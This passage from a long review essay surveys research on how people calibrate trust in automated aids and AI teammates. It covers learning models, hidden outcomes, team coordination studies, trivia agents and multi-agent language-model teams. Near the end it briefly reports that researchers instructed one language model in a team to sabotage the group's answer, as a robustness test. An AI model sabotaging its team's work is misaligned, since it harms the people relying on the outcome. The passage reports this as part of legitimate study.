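| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 2% |

People also cannot easily tell from a short record whether an aid is better than they are. The screener in the worked example judges 70 percent of bags correctly, and the software 85 percent. In about one in six runs of 20 bags, the software will do no better than the screener.

In the formula, one error cancels out about five correct answers. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* lists "negativity bias" as one of three regular features of trust in automation, meaning that failures lower trust more than successes raise it. (The others are that trust at one moment depends heavily on trust just before, and that it stabilizes with repeated use.) Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Good aids rarely make errors, so an error is stronger evidence about an aid's quality than a correct answer is. To demonstrate a bias,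 researchers have to show that people react to errors more strongly than the evidence justifies.

### Expecting perfection

People often expect too much of an aid at first. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. Summarising the results in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015) report that participants with no experience of the aid tended to think it trustworthy, and relied on it even when their own judgement was better. After working with it, they trusted it less and relied on it too little, even when it outperformed them. This under-reliance disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own.

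Psychologists call the expectation that a machine will be flawless a "perfect automation schema". It makes the first visible error very damaging to trust. Someone who expects an aid to be right 90 percent of the time can accept an error without changing their view of it much, but someone who believes it never fails has to give up that belief and has little idea what to believe instead.

However, high expectations don't always make people misjudge an aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers on managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers told participants that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable, but it was 75 percent reliable for everyone. After using it, people who had been told 60 or 75 percent underestimated its reliability, while those who had been told 90 percent judged it more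 accurately. The exaggerated figure may have offset a general tendency to mark the aid down for its errors.

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies found that failures on easy tasks damage trust and reliance more than failures on hard ones, because people notice them more. The assumption that the same tasks are hard for an aid as for people probably adds to the damage.

### Learning from each outcome

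In three experiments published in 2022, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues tracked how people's estimates of an aid's accuracy changed from one decision to the next. Students at the University of Western Australia classified ships on a map, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be right.

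The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it started at either 60 or 90 percent and moved to 75 percent after 40 decisions. In another, it switched between 55 and 95 percent every 40 decisions for two of the three groups. In the last, it started at 90 percent, fell to 30, 50 or 70 percent for 40 decisions, and then recovered.

On average, participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome had a large effect. A later analysis of 240 of the students compared seven models of how people might learn. One of the simplest was the delta rule:

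new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a person who thinks an aid is 80 percent reliable lowers the estimate to 72 percent after an error and raises it to 82 percent after a correct answer.

The model that fitted best overall runs a slow and a fast delta rule at once. It normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the gap between them is large enough to suggest that something has changed. Suppose both estimates start at 80 percent, the learning rates are 0.02 and 0.3, and the switch happens at a gap of 20 points. After an error, the slow estimate is 78 percent and the fast one 56 percent, so the person reports 56. If the aid then gets the next case right, the fast estimate rises to 69 percent, the gap narrows to 10 points, and the person returns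 to the slow estimate, now 79 percent. This matches people who react sharply to one bad answer but still have a sense of the aid's longer record.

The two-speed model fitted the group data best in seven of the eight conditions, but individuals differed widely. Among students whose answers clearly fitted one model best, a model with no learning fitted between 7 and 47 percent, depending on the condition. A model that weighs every past outcome equally, which is the right method if an aid's reliability never changes, fitted at most 9 percent in any condition. Average curves can therefore suggest gradual learning even when many students did not learn that way.

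Giving extra weight to an aid's recent outcomes is a sensible precaution if the aid might change, but a mistake if it is stable. People cannot easily tell which is the case. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability did not match what would be expected from the probabilities of the outcomes.

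### When an aid gets better

Users who lose trust in an early version of an aid may not regain it when the aid improves. Rittenberg and colleagues tested this in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, published in *Human Factors* in 2024. Over 300 trials, the reliability of one group's aid rose from 50 to 100 percent, while that of another group's aid fell from 100 to 50 percent. Trust declined in both groups. According to Dalhousie University, where the team works, automation less than 70 percent reliable tends to keep losing people's trust, while more reliable automation can usually keep some of it.

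Participants did not learn whether their answers were right and could only compare the aid's answers with their own, which would have made the aid's improvement hard to notice. If someone is right 75 percent of the time alone and makes errors independently of the aid, the aid will agree with them on 50 percent of trials when it is guessing and on 75 percent when it is perfect. A person could easily miss that change when it is spread over 300 trials, or put it down to their own improvement.

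Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the experiment with a direct measure of how often people followed the aid. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. Among the 80 people analysed, trust stayed about the same in both groups. People tended to adopt a larger share of the advice that contradicted their answer as the aid improved, and a smaller share as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on an aid can change independently of their trust in it.

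However, this measure can change even if people have learned nothing. Suppose a person who is right 75 percent of the time adopts 40 percent of correct opposing advice and 20 percent of wrong opposing advice, however accurate the aid is. When the aid is right half the time, it is right in only a quarter of their disagreements, so the person adopts 25 percent of its opposing answers. When the aid is perfect, it is right in every disagreement, so the person adopts 40 percent. That 15-point rise is about as large as the trends in the experiment, which were roughly 10 and 15 points over the six blocks of trials. Participants may have been less sure of their wrong answers and so more willing to give them up.

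People can misjudge a changing aid even when they are told the correct answer after every trial. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave another 80 people this feedback on a similar task. People who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with an unreliable one, and neither group's trust followed the later changes in reliability. By the last block, the group that started with a reliable aid had one no better than a coin toss, while the other group had a perfect one, yet the first group still reported more trust.

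This is difficult to reconcile with the ship experiments, where estimates did follow the aid's reliability. Some of the difference may come from the questions people were asked. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the next answer would be right, whereas Holland and Neyedli asked people how far they agreed that they could trust the system. A person may know that an aid has become more accurate and still not feel able to trust it. Reliability also changed by only 10 points at a time in the colour task, less than most of the changes in the ship task.

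### Reliability and difficulty together

A user has more reason to learn about an aid's reliability when the task is hard. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes into circles and ellipses, some easy to tell apart and some difficult. The students worked alone in one session, with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time in another, and with an aid that was right 50 percent of the time in a third. Each aid had its own avatar, and the students saw the correct answer after each trial.

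The researchers compared response times with and without help to measure how efficiently people reached a decision. Correct suggestions generally left efficiency unchanged, though the aid helped with difficult shapes. People were slower with the unreliable aid than alone, and wrong suggestions slowed them more than correct ones. An unreliable aid can slow people down even when they don't follow it, because they still have to consider its answer or make an effort to ignore it.

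In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. Performance now depended less on the aid's overall reliability and more on whether the individual suggestion was correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning how reliable each aid is when the aids are mixed together. A person who consults several systems in a day faces a similar problem.

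The first experiment may understate how much some people rely on a good aid. Zhang and colleagues excluded four participants who were wrong more than half the time when the reliable aid gave bad advice about difficult shapes, reasoning that they were not engaged in the task. Some of them may have been following the aid on purpose, which is reasonable for someone who can barely tell the shapes apart.

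### Outcomes that stay hidden

Feedback after every decision is rare outside the laboratory. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model what happens when people learn the truth only after certain decisions. A decision maker supervises a machine over many cases and tries to make the best choice in each, such as whether to order a biopsy. If they order the biopsy, the result shows whether the machine was right. If they don't, there is no result, and their opinion of the machine stays the same.

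De Véricourt and Gurkan describe a verification bias, in which the decision maker's own choices determine which outcomes they see. They find that under some conditions the decision maker never works out whether the machine is better, and keeps using it while regularly overruling it. The decision maker may also come to believe that the machine is better when it is not. Because of this bias, seeing more cases does not necessarily help.

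A simpler example shows how a bad first impression of an aid can become permanent. Suppose software recommends a biopsy for 100 patients whom a doctor considers healthy, and 30 of them have cancer. A doctor who always overrules the software will miss all 30 cancers and get no biopsy results that reveal the mistake. A doctor who follows it for ten patients chosen at random will find three cancers on average, but has a 14 percent chance of finding one or none. If a poor result persuades the doctor to stop following these recommendations, they will get no further evidence to correct that impression.

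When software recommends a biopsy, doctors can correct too much trust in it more easily than too little, because those who follow the advice keep seeing the results. The opposite is true when the software advises against a biopsy. A doctor who accepts that advice too readily won't see the cancers the software missed, whereas a sceptical doctor who orders the biopsy anyway will find out whether the software was right.

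Some hidden errors surface later. A patient with a missed cancer may return with symptoms, but perhaps months afterwards and to a different doctor. An airport screener who lets a dangerous bag through will probably never hear about it. Experiments that reveal every answer therefore give people a better chance to learn than most jobs do, but people learn slowly even in those experiments.

### Spillover between tasks

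Experience with one task can also change what people do on another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For one crop, participants received a useful hint to ignore the temperature and concentrate on the wind. For the other, they had to work out the relationship themselves, and their predictions were worse.

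Participants studied 20 examples of the aid's predictions and made ten practice predictions with feedback. They then made ten predictions for money, and decided separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the aid's. The aid was as good as possible on both crops for some participants, but for others it made large systematic errors on one crop and was as good as possible only on the other.

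The researchers also varied the unpredictable part of each crop's water needs. In one version it was small but nearly always present, and in the other it was usually absent but occasionally large.

| Crop on which the aid was as good as possible | Type of random variation | Delegation when the aid was also good on the other crop | Delegation when it was bad on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
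| Easy | Rare, large | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard | Rare, large | 71% | 82% |

The aid's errors on the hard crop made people less willing to delegate the easy one, even though the aid still predicted the easy crop much more accurately than they did. When variation was rare but large, this happened without a significant change in people's estimates of the aid's accuracy on the easy crop. Some participants therefore seem to have used the aid less despite knowing that it was good at the task.

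The result in the last row of the table surprised the researchers. When the aid made errors on the easy crop, people became more willing to delegate the hard crop to it and more confident in its predictions for that crop. Perhaps the contrast made the aid look like a specialist. The effect appeared in only one of two versions, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Erlei and colleagues treat any influence of one crop on the other as a violation of "choice independence", the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on something unrelated. But participants might reasonably have doubted that the crops were unrelated, because a system that predicts one plant's water needs badly may have a fault that affects its predictions for other plants too. Participants had seen only 30 rounds of evidence to the contrary.

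In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used tasks with less in common. They had 240 people use one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. Each task had ten trials, and participants saw the correct answer after each one.

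When two people's final estimates for one task differed by 10 points, their starting estimates for the next task differed by about 3 or 4 points in the same direction. Some of this link could reflect personality, since more trusting people will give higher estimates for every task. But the researchers randomized the task order, and the assistant's accuracy on one task also predicted what people expected on the next. Accuracy no longer predicted this once the analysis took people's estimates for the earlier task into account. Experience with one task therefore seems to have carried over by changing people's general opinion of the assistant.

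Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would have judged the system afresh on each task. That is too strict for someone who knows nothing else about a system, because a well-made assistant may well be better at many things. How much users should carry over from one task to another depends on how closely the system's abilities are related, which they have no way of knowing. Plant operators could judge independent controllers separately, but people have less reason to separate the abilities of a single assistant with one name and one manner.

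Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. The size of the prescribed change depends on how firmly people held their initial belief, which the researchers inferred by asking how they would react to a correct or an incorrect answer. For example, if someone starts at 60 percent and gives this belief the same weight as nine past observations, a correct answer should raise the estimate to 64 percent, but a typical participant would go to about 62.

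This caution seems to contradict the strong reactions to recent outcomes in the ship experiments. They could both occur if people adjust their estimates at a fairly steady rate, instead of adjusting a lot at first and less as evidence builds up. If an initial belief has the weight of two observations, the first outcome should move the estimate 1/3 of the way towards 0 or 100 percent, the tenth 1/12 of the way and the fortieth 1/42. Someone who always moves 1/10 of the way will react too little to the first seven outcomes and too much from the ninth onwards, so they would look cautious in a ten-trial task but too reactive in a longer one.

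### A moving and uneven target

All this learning takes time, and an aid's abilities may change in the meantime. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

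In several of the clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the clinicians were initially slightly more accurate than their aids. A doctor who learned from such an aid to prefer their own diagnosis would be right about that aid, but would make many avoidable errors by doing the same with Microsoft's system. If the doctor's and the system's errors on the very hard cases were independent, the system would be the correct one in about nine out of ten cases where only one of them was right. A doctor who saw the outcomes would soon notice a difference that large, but not if they had already stopped consulting diagnostic software.

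The system did about equally well on both sets of cases, while the physicians did worse on the very hard set. Experience with typical patients would therefore lead a doctor to underestimate the system's advantage on the hardest cases.

However, success on hard problems does not guarantee consistency on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, their average fell to 86 percent. The researchers developed the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so errors should be rarer in everyday use.

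Users would have trouble discovering this inconsistency. If a model is right 97 percent of the time, more than half of users would see no errors in their first 20 questions. One correct answer is weak evidence that the model will get the same question right tomorrow, or a similar one worded differently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so someone who has used a model only for text could judge its accuracy on text correctly and still trust it too much the first time they show it a picture.

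## Team experiments: how misjudged expertise disturbs coordination

Members of a team can divide knowledge as well as work. In a couple, for example, one partner may keep track of the bills and the other of birthdays, and each knows what to ask the other. The psychologist Daniel Wegner named this arrangement transactive memory in the 1980s. A team's transactive memory consists of what its members know and their shared understanding of who knows what.

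Researchers often look for three signs of a transactive memory system, following a 2003 questionnaire by Kyle Lewis. Specialisation means members know different things. Credibility means they trust what each member says about his or her own subject. Coordination means they work together smoothly, with little confusion about who does what.

When a team starts using an automated aid, its members have to work out where the aid fits into this system. A new colleague can tell them what he or she knows and has never done before, but they have to find out in some other way what an alarm fails to detect, and they may reach different conclusions.

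### How one wrong belief spreads through a crew

Suppose three people run an airport checkpoint. A screener reads the X-ray images, a searcher opens suspicious bags, and a supervisor assigns the work. They use software that detects most explosives but often flags dense food as a bomb, and it does not check for knives.

The supervisor wrongly believes that the software finds knives too. When the queue gets long, the supervisor tells the screener to give bags only a quick glance unless the software has framed something. This divides the tasks badly because it leaves knives to software that cannot detect them. If the screener finds 80 percent of knives with a proper look and 20 percent with a glance, the share of knives that gets through rises from 20 to 80 percent.

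The searcher could back up the screener by opening a few of the cleared bags, but sees no need because they think the screener is still looking for knives. Knives can therefore get through without anyone deciding to allow it, because each person assumes that someone or something else is checking for them.

Meanwhile, the searcher has found only cheese in dozens of framed bags and now considers the software useless. When the software and the screener both judge a bag free of explosives, the searcher sometimes checks for them anyway. If each search takes three minutes, ten unnecessary ones take up half an hour that the crew could have spent looking for knives.

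The searcher also has the best evidence about the software, because nobody else sees inside the framed bags. But the searcher assumes that everyone already knows about the cheese and doesn't mention it. The screener thinks the software is rarely wrong and doesn't ask. So the screener keeps sending cheese to be searched, and neither learns from the other.

When one person works with an aid, misjudging it affects that person's decisions. In this crew, the supervisor's mistake changes what the screener looks at, even though the screener may know well what the software can do. Experiments have tested parts of this chain, but often without measuring what team members believed about the aid.

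### Adding a better player to a team

In *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski report what happened when automated players joined teams in Dash and Dine, a Nintendo video game in which players have one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. Kogut described the results in *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024).

The researchers recruited 110 two-person teams. Everyone first played four rounds alone to measure their skill. Two teams then played together on one screen as a "firm" of four, and had to avoid bumping into each other as they fetched ingredients. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams, and everyone played six more.

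Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3 percent of the people did better than the AI. If a team's total were the sum of its members' solo scores, replacing one person in a pair with the AI would have raised the total from 12.8 to 13.9 ingredients, or by about 9 percent.

Teams with an AI member collected 8 percent fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than teams that had kept their original members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over all six rounds, it came to about three ingredients, or 4 percent.

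According to Columbia Business School, where Kogut works, people in these teams were less productive individually, anticipated each other's movements less well and collided more often. Low- and medium-skilled teams suffered most. Teams with highly skilled players collected slightly more with the AI than before, perhaps because these players had attention to spare for an unfamiliar partner.

In the first round, scores also fell for all-human teams that shared the screen with a team that had an AI member. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that these neighbouring teams accounted for half of the firms' total loss.

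### What else could explain the loss

The researchers assigned the automated players at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the AI's arrival caused the drop in performance. It is much weaker evidence that people misjudged the AI's skill, because the researchers varied who the partner was, not what people believed about the partner, and several other things changed at the same time.

One possible explanation is that any new partner disrupts a team's routines. The 8 percent gap comes from a comparison with teams that kept their original members, so it includes the loss that any change of member would normally cause. Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019) foresaw this problem in *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, which proposed replacing some players with another person, and an earlier summary of *Super Mario Meets AI* mentions randomly assigned "new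 hires". Kogut says that only the AI's arrival also disrupted the neighbouring team, which suggests that the loss was partly specific to the AI.

Teams also lost a partner they could talk to. The 2019 plan describes Dash and Dine as a game that requires communication, and the built-in AI cannot discuss tactics. A person who knew exactly how good the AI was would still not know which ingredient it was about to fetch. The researchers expected the AI to do the most harm in teams that coordinated by unspoken routine, which depends on knowing what a partner will do next.

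In surveys, players who had worked with the AI also reported less trust, motivation and effort. Although the whole team received a bonus if it did well, 84 percent of respondents preferred their human teammates. That preference need not be a misjudgement, since someone can enjoy playing with a friend more than winning with a machine. Players may also have tried less hard because they correctly expected the AI to do more of the work.

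The recovery by the final round could reflect a team gradually learning what its new AI member could do, or simply learning to stay out of its way. The neighbouring teams' losses are harder to explain by misjudged expertise, because those players had to predict where the AI would go but did not have to decide which jobs to leave to an AI partner.

Driving experiments show that an aid can disturb coordination even if nobody misjudges it. Shirado (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, reports that automatic steering made people less likely to return one another's favours. Giving them a way to communicate did not help, because they rarely used it while the assistance was on.

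*Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* describes a later experiment in which 120 pairs of people drove remote-controlled or virtual cars in a game of chicken, where each driver does best if the other gives way. Automatic steering improved their performance but made them focus more on their own interests. The drivers may have understood the steering system well, but it left them with less reason to deal with each other.

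### Training trust and training communication

Researchers can partly separate trust from communication by training some teams in one and some in the other. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, did this with 30 crews operating a simulated drone. Each crew had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a computer program, but it was really a researcher following a script, so they could decide exactly when the "program" would fail.

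To photograph a target, the team had to coordinate by text message. The navigator told the pilot about the target and any flight restrictions. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera settings, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

Ten crews received each of three kinds of training:

- Control training covered the basic tasks.
- Coordination training added a pilot that set a good example. It sent or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60.
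- Calibration training warned people that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. They experienced a delayed reply and learned to repeat their messages.

Each crew then flew five missions, with two failures in every mission after the first. In some failures, the pilot misunderstood messages or flew towards an enemy position while sending misleading reports. In others, equipment failed; for example, the photographer's screen might lose its flight data, so a teammate had to supply them.

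The researchers measured how well crew members anticipated each other's needs:

anticipation ratio = messages giving information / messages requesting information

A crew that sends 30 messages of the first kind and 20 of the second has a ratio of 1.5. Crews with coordination training had a higher ratio than the other two groups. They also photographed targets more efficiently than the control group and were more likely to overcome the pilot's failures. They did no better with equipment failures, which often required people to find a new route for information instead of sending the usual messages sooner.

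In crews given calibration training, by contrast, agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" held steady, and by the end it was higher than in either of the other groups. A longer trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. These crews overcame no more of the pilot's failures than the control group did.

Steady trust may still be poorly calibrated, especially when the pilot keeps failing, and these ratings cannot be compared directly with the pilot's reliability. Even a perfect estimate of that reliability might not have helped much, because nobody else could fly the drone. Knowing that a member is unreliable helps a crew only if the crew can check that member's work or give the job to someone else.

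The experiment had ten crews in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit of calibration training. The coordination result also needs repeating, because the analysis of photographic efficiency treated hundreds of targets as separate observations even though the same few crews photographed them. It therefore probably overstates how certain the difference is.

The coordination training changed one member's behaviour, and the whole crew communicated better afterwards. One member's behaviour can also make a team communicate worse. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a program with limited communication skills seemed to lead its human teammates to share less information. A team could lose information this way even if nobody misjudged the program's expertise.

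### An AI teammate with unknown information

An aid's expertise also depends on what information it has, and its teammates may not know what that is. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 215 people in 81 teams a hidden-profile task, in which the best option looks mediocre to each member alone and the team can identify it only by combining what its members know.

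Each team had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. There were ten facts about each candidate, some good and some bad, and all counted equally. Every member knew the same four facts about each candidate, plus two that no other member knew.

| Information available | Best candidate: good and bad facts | Each other candidate: good and bad facts |
|---|---|---|
| One member's | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
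| Two members' combined | 5 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| All three members' combined | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had all the facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only the facts that person would have had. Teams knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

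The three-person teams without the AI, Alex, chose correctly 28 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Teams with the fully informed Alex chose correctly 68 percent of the time. Two people with the partly informed Alex were correct 29 percent of the time, about the same as the teams without Alex.

Alex recommended the right candidate when fully informed and a wrong one when partly informed. Teams accepted the right recommendation 79 percent of the time and the wrong one 41 percent of the time, so they could to some extent tell good advice from bad. However, teams that rejected the wrong recommendation still had to combine Alex's facts with their own to find the right candidate.

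The teams rarely chose the right candidate, even though they discussed at length the facts that only Alex had. Of the 22 teams that got Alex to list all its facts, only five chose correctly. In all eight teams that chose correctly with the partly informed Alex, at least one person had preferred the right candidate before the discussion.

People trusted the partly informed Alex less than the fully informed version, rating it 3.21 rather than 3.47 on a five-point scale. Zercher and colleagues suggest this was because nobody else could confirm the facts that only it had. But people gave these ratings after the discussion, so the lower trust may have resulted from difficulties in the discussion rather than caused them.

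The table also shows that two people who remembered and combined all their own facts could have chosen correctly without Alex. They would have seen that the best candidate had five good points and three bad ones, and that each of the others had four of each. Distrust of the AI cannot be the whole explanation for the pairs' failure, because they also failed to combine what they knew.

The strongest causal result is that adding a fully informed AI, Alex, to three-person teams improved their decisions. The comparison between the two versions of Alex is less clear because the number of people also changed. Teams with the fully informed Alex still made some wrong decisions, although following its recommendation would always have given the right answer.

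### Leaving more work to an AI partner

When a partner can both advise on the work and do it, people also have to decide how to divide it. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank. Both partners could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. The researchers told participants only afterwards whether their partner was human.

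People with an AI partner left 58 percent of the text to it, while the average in human pairs is necessarily 50 percent. They made 62 percent fewer text edits themselves than people in human pairs but sent 62 percent more messages. A larger share of their messages concerned the task, and a smaller share was social or emotional. They also submitted 50 percent more advertisements per person. Their text was better than that of the human pairs, but their pictures were slightly worse.

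Because partners were assigned at random, we can conclude that having an AI partner caused these differences, but not that people chose to delegate more because they thought the AI was better at writing. Ju and Aral measured delegation by how much of the text the partner produced. An AI that quickly fills in a headline will raise this figure even if nobody asked it to. The measure also leaves out pictures, so it doesn't show whether people noticed that the AI was weak at them and kept that job for themselves.

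People who realised that their partner was an AI let it write more of the text than people who thought it was human. This is only a correlation, and an AI that wrote more may have been easier to recognise. The researchers also counted neutral answers as belief in an AI partner. By that measure, 94.5 percent of people with an AI partner identified it correctly, but only 57.6 percent of people with a human partner did.

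Leaving more text to the AI was associated with better text but not better pictures, and it made the advertisements more alike. A person who leaves everything to such a partner loses some of the benefit of two partners with different strengths. Still, Ju and Aral's results are a useful counterexample to the Nintendo experiment. People could tell this AI what they wanted and had 40 minutes to get used to it, and productivity went up.

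*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with professionals at Procter & Gamble, offers similar evidence. Individuals working with AI performed about as well as two-person teams without it. So an AI that disrupts one kind of team may be able to do much of a teammate's job in other kinds of work.

### When one AI confirms a wrong answer

A team with several aids has to keep track of what each one is good at. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026), using two live trivia tournaments. In these, 23 experienced players in nine teams competed alongside 16 AI agents whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent.

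Before each round, every team chose two agents. Players knew only the agents' nicknames at first, but could see how they performed as the tournament went on. The agents that teams chose earlier generally scored more points. The correlation was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, though each figure covers only eight agents and the second was not statistically significant. Players seem to have formed a rough shared idea of which agents were worth choosing.

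On some questions, teams raced to answer first, and a wrong answer kept the whole team from trying again. Teams could mute an agent to stop it from answering these questions. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its teammates promptly asked to mute it. A muted agent could still make suggestions on other questions, so a team that distrusted its timing could keep using its knowledge.

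The researchers estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. The teams gained 79 percent of the points that perfect muting would have added, but they muted an agent at exactly the right time in only 9 percent of cases. They were too late in 73 percent of cases and too early in 18 percent. When they were too early, it was by almost ten questions on average.

On the other questions, the human players agreed on an answer before they saw the two agents' suggestions. Their first answers were right 43 percent of the time and their final answers 82 percent. An agent picked at random was right 59 percent of the time. Teams gave up a correct answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7 percent of cases and did not adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9 percent.

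These errors are much rarer than in most experiments on individuals. One reason may be that experienced players know when they don't know something. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in its answer, and in 96 percent of those cases it adopted an agent's answer. Another reason may be that the players could talk to each other. In one case, the team had given the same answer as an agent with 95 percent confidence. A player argued that the other agent's explanation cited the question more closely, and the team switched to that agent's answer, which was correct.

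Teams did much worse when one agent confirmed their wrong answer and the other had the right one, failing to adopt the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had the correct one abandoned it more than 10 percent of the time.

Agreement is often a good reason to keep an answer, although Gor and colleagues call the first pattern confirmation bias. Suppose teams and agents have the average accuracies above, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers match one time in five. An answer that one agent confirms and the other disputes is then right about 71 percent of the time, up from 43 percent before any advice. If two wrong answers match three times in five, perhaps because the same clue misleads everyone, the figure falls to about 49 percent. So teams need to know both how often an agent is right and how often it makes the same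 mistakes they do.

The researchers did not randomly assign whether an agent agreed with a team. Questions on which an agent repeats a team's mistake may be especially misleading, so the team might have kept its wrong answer even without the agent's agreement. The tournament therefore shows when teams made errors, but not how many of those errors the agreement caused.

In the recorded discussions, players explained 55 percent of their decisions by agreement between the agents and 35 percent by their own knowledge. They mentioned an agent's reputation in only 2 percent. Players apparently used what they had learned about the agents when they chose teammates, but seldom when they decided which answer to accept.

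### When teammates disagree about the same aid

A team can judge an aid's accuracy correctly on average and still coordinate badly. Suppose an aid is right 80 percent of the time. One member thinks it is right 95 percent of the time and another thinks 65 percent, so their average estimate is correct. The first sees no need to check the aid's work, while the second assumes that any sensible colleague is checking it. If they never discuss it, an error may get through that each would have caught working alone.

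Researchers can easily miss this kind of disagreement. Johnson and colleagues, for instance, averaged the navigator's and photographer's ratings of the pilot into one trust score per crew, so a crew with two ratings of three would have the same score as a crew with ratings of one and five.

Disagreement about an aid can also help a team if its members know they disagree. The sceptic can check the aid's advice, and the enthusiast can make sure the team doesn't ignore good advice. They need to agree on who will do which job, even if they never agree on how good the aid is.

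Unequal access to an aid can lead team members to view it differently, because a person who uses it all day sees successes and failures that colleagues only hear about. Han and Ren (2025), in *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, assigned 60 two-person teams to work with AI for both members, for one member or for neither. The teams in which only one person had access produced the best work and finished fastest.

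The researchers link the better work to negative exchanges between the partners, which accompanied greater differences in how they thought about the task. They link the faster work to one partner asking more of the questions. Transactive memory offers a related explanation. If only one partner can use the AI, both know who is responsible for consulting it, and the other partner has reason to think independently. If both can use it, they may ask it the same things or each assume that the other has checked the answer.

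The experiment can show that unequal access improved these teams' results, but not which of these explanations is right, because the researchers randomised access but not how partners talked to each other. The teams were also small and temporary. In a larger team, one person's mistaken view of the AI could affect everyone, since nobody else would have the experience to correct it.

### When teams of language models ignore their expert

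Teams of AI models can misuse expertise too. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (February 2026), Pappu, El and colleagues had groups of four language models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent lower than their best member. For example, a team that scores 60 when its best member scores 80 is 25 percent lower.

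To test whether the models had trouble identifying the expert, the researchers sometimes told the team which member it was. On a task about surviving a disaster at sea, this helped only a little, and the team still did much worse than the expert alone. The models could mostly identify the expert but kept compromising between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams diluted the expert's view even more.

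According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams reliably perform as well as their expert once they know who it is, so this result may not apply to people. It does show that recognising expertise and acting on it are separate steps. The models' tendency to compromise also had a benefit, as the team's performance hardly suffered when the researchers instructed one member to sabotage it.

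## Evidence from workplaces: professionals, surveys and accidents

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or less. Professionals know their work far better and have more to lose from a mistake, so they might judge an aid more accurately.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

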